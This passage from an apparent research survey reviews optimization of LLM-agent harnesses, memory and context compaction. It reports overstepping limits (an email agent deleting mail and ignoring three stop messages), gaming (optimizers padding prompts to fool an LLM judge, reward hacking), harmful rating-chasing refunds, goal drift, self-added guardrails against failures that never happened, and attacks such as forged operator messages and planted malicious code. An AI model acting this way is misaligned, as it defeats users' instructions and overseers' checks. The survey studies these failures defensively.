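*Meta-Harness* (2026) gives the optimizer access to almost everything, rather than a short horizon. According to *HERO* (2026), an agent reads the source code, traces and scores of earlier harnesses and writes new candidates. It can change the prompts, the memory, the sequence of model calls and how the system checks its own output. When *HERO* ran the method on four benchmarks, GPT-5 wrote three candidates per round, and *HERO* kept the original harness if none scored higher.

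An optimizer can read a lot and pass on only a little. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that a harness Meta-Harness found for classifying text was more accurate than several other methods and used fewer context tokens.

How much the traces add depends on the optimizer's prior knowledge. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReAPO, an optimizer that can inspect each example's score and trace before it revises a prompt, and compares it with a version that sees only the average score after each round. On HotpotQA, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the optimizer, ReAPO reached 68.5%, while the average-only version never improved on the original prompt's 39.3%. With GPT-5 as the optimizer, the gap narrowed to 68.2% versus 66.8%.

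The gap returned on some business tasks that GPT-5 was less likely to have met in training:

| Task | Original prompt | GPT-5 sees average scores | GPT-5 also sees results and traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 70.7% | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Insurance claim history | 66.6% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Scheduling meetings | 51.4% | 36.1% | 71.1% |
| Routing customer requests | 79.8% | 72.3% | 76.3% |

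Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 can write a good prompt for a familiar kind of task from memory, but needs to see what went wrong on an unfamiliar one. The scheduling result fits this well, because optimizing without traces made the agent much worse. But optimizing made the agent worse at routing requests both with and without traces.

Optimizing an agent's prompts from a summary of each trace helped only slightly in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper used VeruSAGE-Bench, a set of tasks in which an agent has to prove that code written in Rust is correct. The original agent solved 42.5% of the tasks. Optimizing from summaries raised this to 45.3%, while GEPA reached 47.2% and the paper's own method, STRACE, reached 58.5%. The percentages are consistent with 106 test tasks, which would put STRACE 14 tasks ahead of the summaries.

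### Tracing a failure to its cause

STRACE addresses a weakness that short horizons and summaries share. The step where an error appears may not be the one that caused it. For example, a program might crash at step 50 because a planning module made up a parameter at step 5. A short horizon leaves out the cause, and a complete trace surrounds it with dozens of irrelevant steps. STRACE tries to keep only the steps that could have contributed:

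1. A model reads the agent's source code and maps which modules use the output of which others, and which ones decide what runs next.
2. The software groups the failed runs by the errors and sequences of modules they contain, then picks a few examples from each group.
3. For each example, STRACE works backwards from the visible error and discards any step with no connection to it on the map. A model then looks for the first step that went wrong.
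4. The optimizer writes a general rule and adds it to the instructions of the module responsible.

In one run, STRACE selected 25 failures and attributed 12 of them to an earlier module than the one where the error appeared. One agent kept calling the same repair module until it ran out of time. The repair module looked faulty, but an earlier module had sent it a problem it wasn't suited to. These are the optimizer's own diagnoses, so the count of 12 is accurate only if they are correct.

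Chang and colleagues also removed parts of the method, and the results don't fully support their explanation of why it works:

| Version | Tasks solved | Cost of optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 56% | $2.96 |
| Whole traces, not cut to the cause | 54% | $5.93 |
| Only the module where the error appeared | 54% | $2.88 |
| No selection of representative failures | 46% | $8.45 |
| No map of the modules | 48% | $5.10 |

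If this test used 50 tasks, as the percentages suggest, choosing which failures to read gained five tasks and cutting traces down to the cause gained one. The cuts also halved the cost compared with whole traces, which is a good reason to make them. But the main benefit seems to have come from giving the optimizer a varied set of failures, and a simpler system could do that without looking for causes. STRACE also requires the agent's source code, so it can't be used unmodified on an agent whose workings are hidden.

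### Whether agents act on the lessons

A lesson from past runs helps only if the agent uses it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use their memories by tampering with them. If scrambling a memory doesn't change how the agent performs, the agent probably wasn't using its contents. The study covered four existing memory systems, which supply raw traces of successful past runs, condensed experience such as written lessons, or both.

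The researchers altered raw traces by deleting the content, shuffling the steps, or substituting runs from unrelated tasks. They altered lessons by deleting the content, corrupting some of the words, or substituting irrelevant statements or strings of symbols such as "%$#&". In household tasks from ALFWorld, an agent using Qwen3-235B succeeded 78.4% of the time with its memory intact. Substituting unrelated traces cut this to 47.8%, while replacing its lessons with symbols left it at 77.6%, one fewer success in 134 games. GPT-5.2 also fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the steps of its own past runs were shuffled.

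The agents might have neglected the lessons because they had more useful material to read. To test this, Zhao and colleagues used ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but corrupted, irrelevant and meaningless lessons worked almost as well as real ones, and occasionally better. The pattern was the same with Gemini 3 Pro. Perhaps a section labeled as past experience changes how a model approaches a task, whatever the section contains.

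Some of these tests are weaker than they look. In one corrupted lesson, most people could still easily follow the instruction to look up the exact name when search results conflict. The intact lesson was also so generic that a capable model would probably do the same thing without it, in which case corrupting it would make no difference. The test with symbols is stronger, but it too shows only that the agents made little use of these particular lessons.

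The strong reaction to raw traces also has more than one explanation. Models tend to copy what is in their context, so an unrelated run may mislead them. Removing the traces also lowered performance on most tasks, which suggests that good examples helped. But all the raw traces came from successful runs, so the result supports showing an agent what worked before and doesn't test Ji's advice to show the agent its errors.

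Lessons can do harm when an agent does follow them. In one case, a user asked how much money to expect back for a canceled order, including shipping. The agent's memory included a lesson not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, so it wrongly reported $2,126.32 from the list of orders. Without the memory, it opened the order and found the correct amount, $365.42. Zhao and colleagues examined tasks that agents failed with their lessons but solved without them. With Qwen3-32B, the most common problem was that a lesson distracted the agent from the user's request. This accounted for 62% to 79% of these failures, depending on the website.

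They also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of several Qwen3 models. Lessons had little influence at any layer, past runs had a moderate amount, and the current run had the most, especially in the later layers. The measure is rough, but it suggests a problem for designs that combine the two traditions. If an agent's context is full of its own failed calls, a line from the optimizer at the top of the prompt may not change its behaviour. Putting the lesson in code, such as a function that converts dates, avoids the problem because the model doesn't have to read it.

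Neither kind of memory made much difference on questions that mostly require factual knowledge. On one such benchmark, Qwen3-32B answered 62 of 100 questions correctly with its memory intact and between 63 and 65 with every altered version.

### Lessons that do work

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, got much better results from condensed experience. (This is a different group from the one that tested masking in search agents.) Their system, TQG-Exp, writes lessons about procedures and common mistakes, both for individual tasks and for types of task. In ALFWorld, it can also show the agent successful traces from similar tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average success over three attempts was:

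| What the agent received | Familiar settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| No past experience | 68.6% | 74.9% |
| Lessons | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| Lessons and successful traces | 96.2% | 90.8% |

The lessons account for more than four fifths of the improvement in familiar settings and nearly all of it in new ones. TQG-Exp also did slightly better than MemRL, which stores complete traces, while using about a third as many tokens per attempt in familiar settings.

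The difference may lie in how TQG-Exp tests its lessons. It attempts each training task several times with retrieved lessons and several times without, then gives every attempt a loss:

loss = (1 − y) + (1 − Q)

Here y is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. Q measures how cleanly the agent worked, and is calculated as

Q = exp(−(length penalty + share of invalid actions + loop penalty + early-error penalty))

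Suppose the booking agent succeeds in ten steps, an average length, but has a call rejected at step 4. One action in ten is invalid, and the early-error penalty is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Q is exp(−0.7), or about 0.50, and the loss is also about 0.50. A booking with no errors would have a loss of 0. TQG-Exp raises a lesson's value when attempts that used the lesson had a lower loss than attempts without it, and retrieves higher-valued lessons more often.

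When Zhang and colleagues replaced this loss with a simple record of success or failure, the system with lessons alone scored 78.8% in familiar settings, down from 91.4%. The agent still received lessons in the same format, so their content must have mattered. This makes it unlikely that agents ignore condensed experience in general. Both teams used ALFWorld, but they tested different models and lessons, and Zhang and colleagues didn't scramble theirs. Most likely, agents ignore vague advice but can use specific, tested advice.

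### When a rewritten memory collapses

Optimizers tend to shorten specific lessons. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which introduced the ACE memory system, calls this brevity bias. Repeated optimization can turn a detailed prompt into a short, generic one, which works poorly for tasks that depend on many small facts about particular tools.

The paper also describes a more abrupt failure on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps. A model rewrote the whole memory after each round. Once the memory had grown large, the model replaced it with a much shorter, less informative summary, and the agent's performance dropped sharply. The paper calls this context collapse. ACE instead builds up a detailed playbook, using separate model roles to attempt tasks, reflect on the results and maintain the playbook.

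Repeatedly rewriting the whole memory is risky even if no single rewrite loses much. If each rewrite independently keeps a given lesson with probability r, the lesson survives n rewrites with probability r^n. At r = 0.98, only about 36% of lessons would survive 50 rewrites. An optimizer that edits one entry at a time puts only that entry at risk. But its memory will grow, so the agent will need to retrieve the right entries, as Voyager does from its skill library.

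### The optimizer has a history too

ReAPO is itself a ReAct agent that builds up its own history. So is ReASearch, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*. One model decides which prompts or programs to test, reads the results, makes changes and chooses when to abandon an approach. A long search fills the model's context with failed attempts, so its designers must also decide whether it should see its own history or whether an outer optimizer should choose what it sees.

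Li and colleagues' optimizer, ReASearch, manages its own history with a mixture of designs already used for ordinary agents. It reads its interaction history, which a tool condenses when it gets too long. It also keeps a file of lessons about what worked, what failed and what to try next. When it optimizes a program, a separate agent makes the edits so that the details don't fill the main context. When it optimizes a prompt, the designers let it read complete traces from training examples but show it only the average score on validation examples, because seeing more could lead it to tailor the prompt to those examples.

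ReASearch sometimes benefited from seeing its past failures. While improving an image classifier, it tried averaging the model's weights over time, and accuracy twice collapsed to about 1%. It traced the problem to statistics that the averaging had left out of date, fixed them, and gained about half a percentage point. Claude Code hit the same failure on the same task, with the same time limit, and never returned to the idea. ReASearch's final classifier scored 84.0%, and Claude Code's scored 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute ReASearch's overall lead in such tasks to its harness, which puts the best result, recent experiments, lessons and warnings about lack of progress into the prompt at every turn. The harness gives the optimizer something close to typed state.

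An optimizer can also carry a mistake forward. In the insurance task, one of ReAPO's early revisions told the agent to return its answer as plain text, although the software accepted answers only through a submission tool. ReAPO always builds each prompt on the previous one, and every later version inherited the instruction. With GPT-5 as both optimizer and agent, ReAPO finished at 80.2%, while GEPA reached 90.3%. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, so it can continue from one that lacks the mistake without discarding everything it has learned.

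A designer could add another optimizer to improve the first one's prompt and memory, then another to improve that one. Nie and colleagues mention this infinite regress and set it aside. In practice, it stops wherever a person writes the harness by hand. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve an agent's harness, suggests that stopping early may sacrifice little performance. The harnesses that come with commercial coding agents gave their models no consistent advantage as optimizers, while newer models generally did better than older ones. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* instead merges the levels by training one model both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness.

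An optimizer may benefit from seeing its own history even if an agent doesn't. Because an optimizer can test its edits before anyone depends on them, copying an old mistake may only waste a round, provided that the tests catch it. An optimizer can also make more use of its failures, because what it learns from a rejected edit applies to every later run. This fits Lee and colleagues' navigation experiment, where the optimizer did best when it could read its own past revisions as well as the agent's traces.

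## Inspecting, correcting and securing what the agent remembers

An optimizer's tests usually measure whether the agent completes more tasks. The operator also needs to know whether the agent will follow its rules and, if it breaks one, to find and remove the cause.

The best argument for the outer optimizer is that its output is an ordinary file. A person can read a new prompt, compare it with last week's version, run it on held-out tasks, and restore the old version if bookings start to fail. Nobody can review in advance the behaviour that an agent picks up halfway through a 200-step run, because the text that produces it doesn't exist until the run is under way.

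An advantage of visible history is that it stops influencing the agent when the task ends. Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a service always returns an error when called with a certain parameter. If the harness stores that belief, the agent avoids the call in later runs and never collects the evidence that would correct it. If the agent handles 200 bookings a day and the operator takes a week to notice a bad lesson, up to 1,400 runs will have used it.

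### Instructions lost in compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue said the agent lost her instruction at that point. A screenshot on the programmer Simon Willison's blog shows the agent working through her old email while she sent it three messages telling it to stop.

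Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, while a conference speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent deleted the entire inbox. Yue's explanation, a lost instruction, could account for why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after three new messages.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the model gpt-oss-120b. (They are a different group from those behind Voyager and *The Cost of Failure*.) The harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, and the agent then received a scripted message to continue, which didn't approve any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterward. In 75 sessions, the summary omitted the instruction not to delete without approval, and the agent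 deleted emails in 28 of those. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so having a rule in the context doesn't guarantee the agent follows it.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on rules such as not emailing anyone outside the company. With the rule in the full history, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of attempts, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules that a company had chosen for itself, but by 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's personal data. A safety test that used only obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the problem.

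Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. Each figure is the share of 15 attempts that broke the rule:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summarizer, not the agent, causes the failure. The table supports blaming the summarizer, since GLM's summaries were much safer for every agent. But the agent mattered too, since the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. The compaction was also severe. As Chen tightened the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

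Stronger models on longer tasks lose rules too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program from its behaviour. Three rules barred them from copying the original, using the internet, or wrapping the original in new code. Although the harness asked for summaries that preserved the user's constraints, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

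The scores gave little sign of this. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well whether the harness compacted their history often or rarely, because an agent can reread its own code from the disk. It can't do the same for a rule that existed only in the conversation once compaction has removed it. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of the user's requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. But Salle and colleagues didn't find that the losses caused cheating. In their runs, agents that broke the rules started doing so before the first compaction.

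Every design that condenses a history during a task has this weakness, including a ReAct agent whose task outgrows its context. Learned editing, as in AgeMem, may have it too. Du warns that such a system could delete safety-critical information. *Beyond Heuristics* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes blocking any deletion whose effects are too uncertain, but presents no experiments.

The safeguard with the best evidence is to keep rules away from the summarizer. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any standing instructions to a separate list, which the harness added to the context after each compaction. This raised the share of instructions that survived compaction from 1–12% to over 90%, and raised compliance on questions with two possible answers from about 54%, close to chance, to 93–96%.

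Chen's version, called pinning, puts the exact rule back after every compaction and uses about 47 tokens. It reduced violations to zero for all seven models, and agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions. Rules in the system message, the standing instructions at the start of the context, also survived, because the harness didn't compact that part. This favours the optimizer tradition, since an optimized prompt normally sits in the system message, but a ReAct agent's designer can put rules there too.

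Pinning is weaker against an attacker. When a message in the recent context falsely claimed to come from the operator and withdrew the rule, agents broke it in 17% of attempts. Labelling the rule as one that no message could override reduced the rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that operators need a way to change rules that doesn't pass through the text the model reads. An attacker who controls a document can also get the summarizer to leave a rule out. Pinning stopped the simpler forms of this attack in every test.

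### Wrong memories that spread

An agent's memory can also preserve errors. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, even if that output was wrong. If the harness then stores the new run too, an error can spread from task to task.

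They gave three agents the same starting memory and changed only which new runs the harness added to it. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly:

| Runs added to memory | Questions about health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
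| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run was worse than storing none, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. Having a language model approve what was stored helped a great deal with health records, but left the driving agent worse off than with no new memories. The last row stands in for careful human review, since an agent in real use doesn't have the correct answers. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might copy less.

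These memories were raw records, so storing raw traces doesn't protect an agent from its old mistakes. Stored lessons may be worse, though. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a faulty lesson shapes a run, and the record of that run leads the agent to write the same faulty lesson again. The paper's alternative keeps the raw traces and their outcomes. Before each task, a selector similar to MemCon's decides whether to show the agent old traces directly or have a model write guidance from them. The harness discards this guidance when the task ends.

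Across three benchmarks and three models, this design averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for stored traces, 49.0% for stored lessons and 49.3% for both together. A narrower comparison changed only whether the harness kept or discarded the guidance:

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
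| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence against keeping untested lessons, especially with weaker models. It applies less to an optimizer that tests each lesson before storing it, as TQG-Exp does. The evidence for the loop is also only a correlation between earlier and later lessons.

If the loop is real, deleting a bad lesson isn't enough, because the runs it influenced remain in memory. Wang and colleagues label each stored run m with P(m), the set of lessons in the agent's context during that run. A new lesson written from a group of runs H then has the ancestors

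P(H) = the union of P(m) for every m in H

They use these labels for analysis, but an operator could also use them to correct the memory. After deleting a lesson, the operator would search for every run that had read it and recheck any lessons drawn from those runs. Restoring last week's copy of the whole memory is simpler, but it also discards every good lesson added since then.

Attackers can exploit an agent's lasting memory by planting material that the agent will save. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this with agents that turn public code into reusable tools. They made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular projects. None of the six models they tested refused more than 7.3% of the samples. Explicitly telling the models to check for safety raised the refusal rate to about 69% for the two models whose results they report, so nearly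 a third of the samples would still have become tools. An agent without lasting memory can also run malicious code, but it doesn't keep the code for the next user.

### Higher scores without better work

An operator who tests an artifact before release needs a test that measures the right thing. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, a 2024 paper, GPT-3.5 wrote essays and revised them using scores and comments from a language-model judge. The judge's scores rose while human experts' ratings of the essays stalled or fell. The problem was worse when the writer and the judge saw the same context, and milder with GPT-4. A judge that has read the earlier drafts and its own comments may reward an essay for following its advice, even if the advice was bad. Designers therefore have to decide how much history to show the judge as well as the agent.

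An optimizer can exploit a judge without breaking any rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system for finding software defects in which the judge gave high marks to explanations containing certain keywords. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those keywords. The score went up, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. A person who read the new prompt might well have noticed, which supports reviewing artifacts, but an automatic process based on the score would have released the prompt. The judge's own tuning also failed to generalize. After tuning, it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a subset of 15 directories, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories.

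Longer optimization creates more opportunities for reward hacking, in which an agent's score improves without a real improvement in its work. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote code to make it faster or better, using a public set of tests while the researchers held back another. The rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

Some bad edits don't inflate the score. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) examines self-improving harnesses that add protections against failures that never happened. A held-out test might not catch such an edit if the agent does equally well with or without it. Du suggests requiring every lesson to cite specific past episodes. A reviewer could then check that the failure was real, although the cited episodes could still be unusual.

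*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. The harness under test runs in a container without network access, and the held-out tasks are never in it. The system copies the evaluator, task definitions and tests before each edit and restores them afterward, so an optimizer gains nothing by changing them. The final harness scored 93.3 for security on the tasks used during the search. On held-out tasks, a combined measure gave 86.7 for familiar types and 66.7 for unfamiliar ones. Because the measures differ, the exact size of the drop is unknown, but an operator should use the held-out scores.

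Optimization doesn't always lead to reward hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the signal that guides the agent's work on a task is separate from the one that selects new versions of the agent. On 38 test cases of a kind not used for selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% and then 32% for later versions. The rate for a version designed by people was 39%. The results don't show which edits caused the decline. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), scores fell little or not at all from validation to test. On WebShop, where the reward was easier to exploit, the optimizer made no changes.

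### Experience that makes an agent less safe

Even accurate lessons about how to finish tasks can weaken an agent's caution. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and distil strategies from its runs. When they then asked it for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. Agents often make little use of condensed lessons, but these lessons affected refusals even though they weren't about refusing. They didn't report a comparison with unrelated text of the same length, so part of the drop could come from having a lot of coding advice in the context.

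Rewriting an agent's workflow had a similar effect. The optimizer AFlow improved a coding system by having it write three solutions and combine or choose among them, but refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one. A reviewer would have seen nothing suspicious in this workflow, so reviewers need to run safety tests as well as read the artifact.

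Raw experience also caused problems. Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past actions in areas such as sales and medicine, along with the ratings that followed. The models often chose whatever had earned high ratings, even when it harmed the user or the business, and never did so without the records. In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved steadily until about round 60, when its safety fell sharply. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund. It then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings.

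Telling agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves helped somewhat. It raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9% and reduced harmful choices in the rating experiment from 71.8% to 51.4%. A similar safety instruction in the AFlow workflow raised refusals to only 13.1%.

A visible history can change an agent's goal within a single task. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio for maximum profit while messages urged them to favour the environment. They measured drift as

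drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

where S is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. With 80% of the budget in the right stocks and the rest in the wrong ones, drift is 0.2.

The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps when they started from an empty history. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In a longer version with a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

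In another experiment, the researchers had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, and Sonnet usually did so with reasoning turned on. So even if an operator revises and tests an artifact well, a running agent may keep following its old transcript. Starting a new context after such a change is an obvious precaution, but a written handoff could carry the old goal into it.

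### Complete logs for people

The harness can keep the agent's context short while storing the complete history for the operator, where the model never sees it. Giving the agent access to that record as well doesn't necessarily help it. Salle and colleagues saved the entire history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. No model's score clearly improved, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

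A person who reads an agent's complete transcript may still not know what the model saw. Yue's conversation with her agent contained her instruction, so someone reading all of it might conclude that the agent had ignored her. Only a copy of the context after compaction could show whether the instruction was still there. A useful log therefore records the exact text the model read at each call, along with the version of every prompt and lesson in it. Codex encrypts its summaries, so users cannot check whether an instruction survived. Du adds that a bad memory operation usually produces a slightly worse answer rather than an error message, and that few systems keep the detailed logs needed to find one.

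Complete logs have drawbacks. They hold whatever personal information passed through the agent, and if a user asks the operator to delete that information, the operator has to find it in the log and in any lessons drawn from it. Logs also don't stop an agent that is already doing damage. Yue could see what her agent was doing, but her messages didn't stop it. An operator therefore also needs a way to halt the agent that doesn't depend on the model obeying a message.
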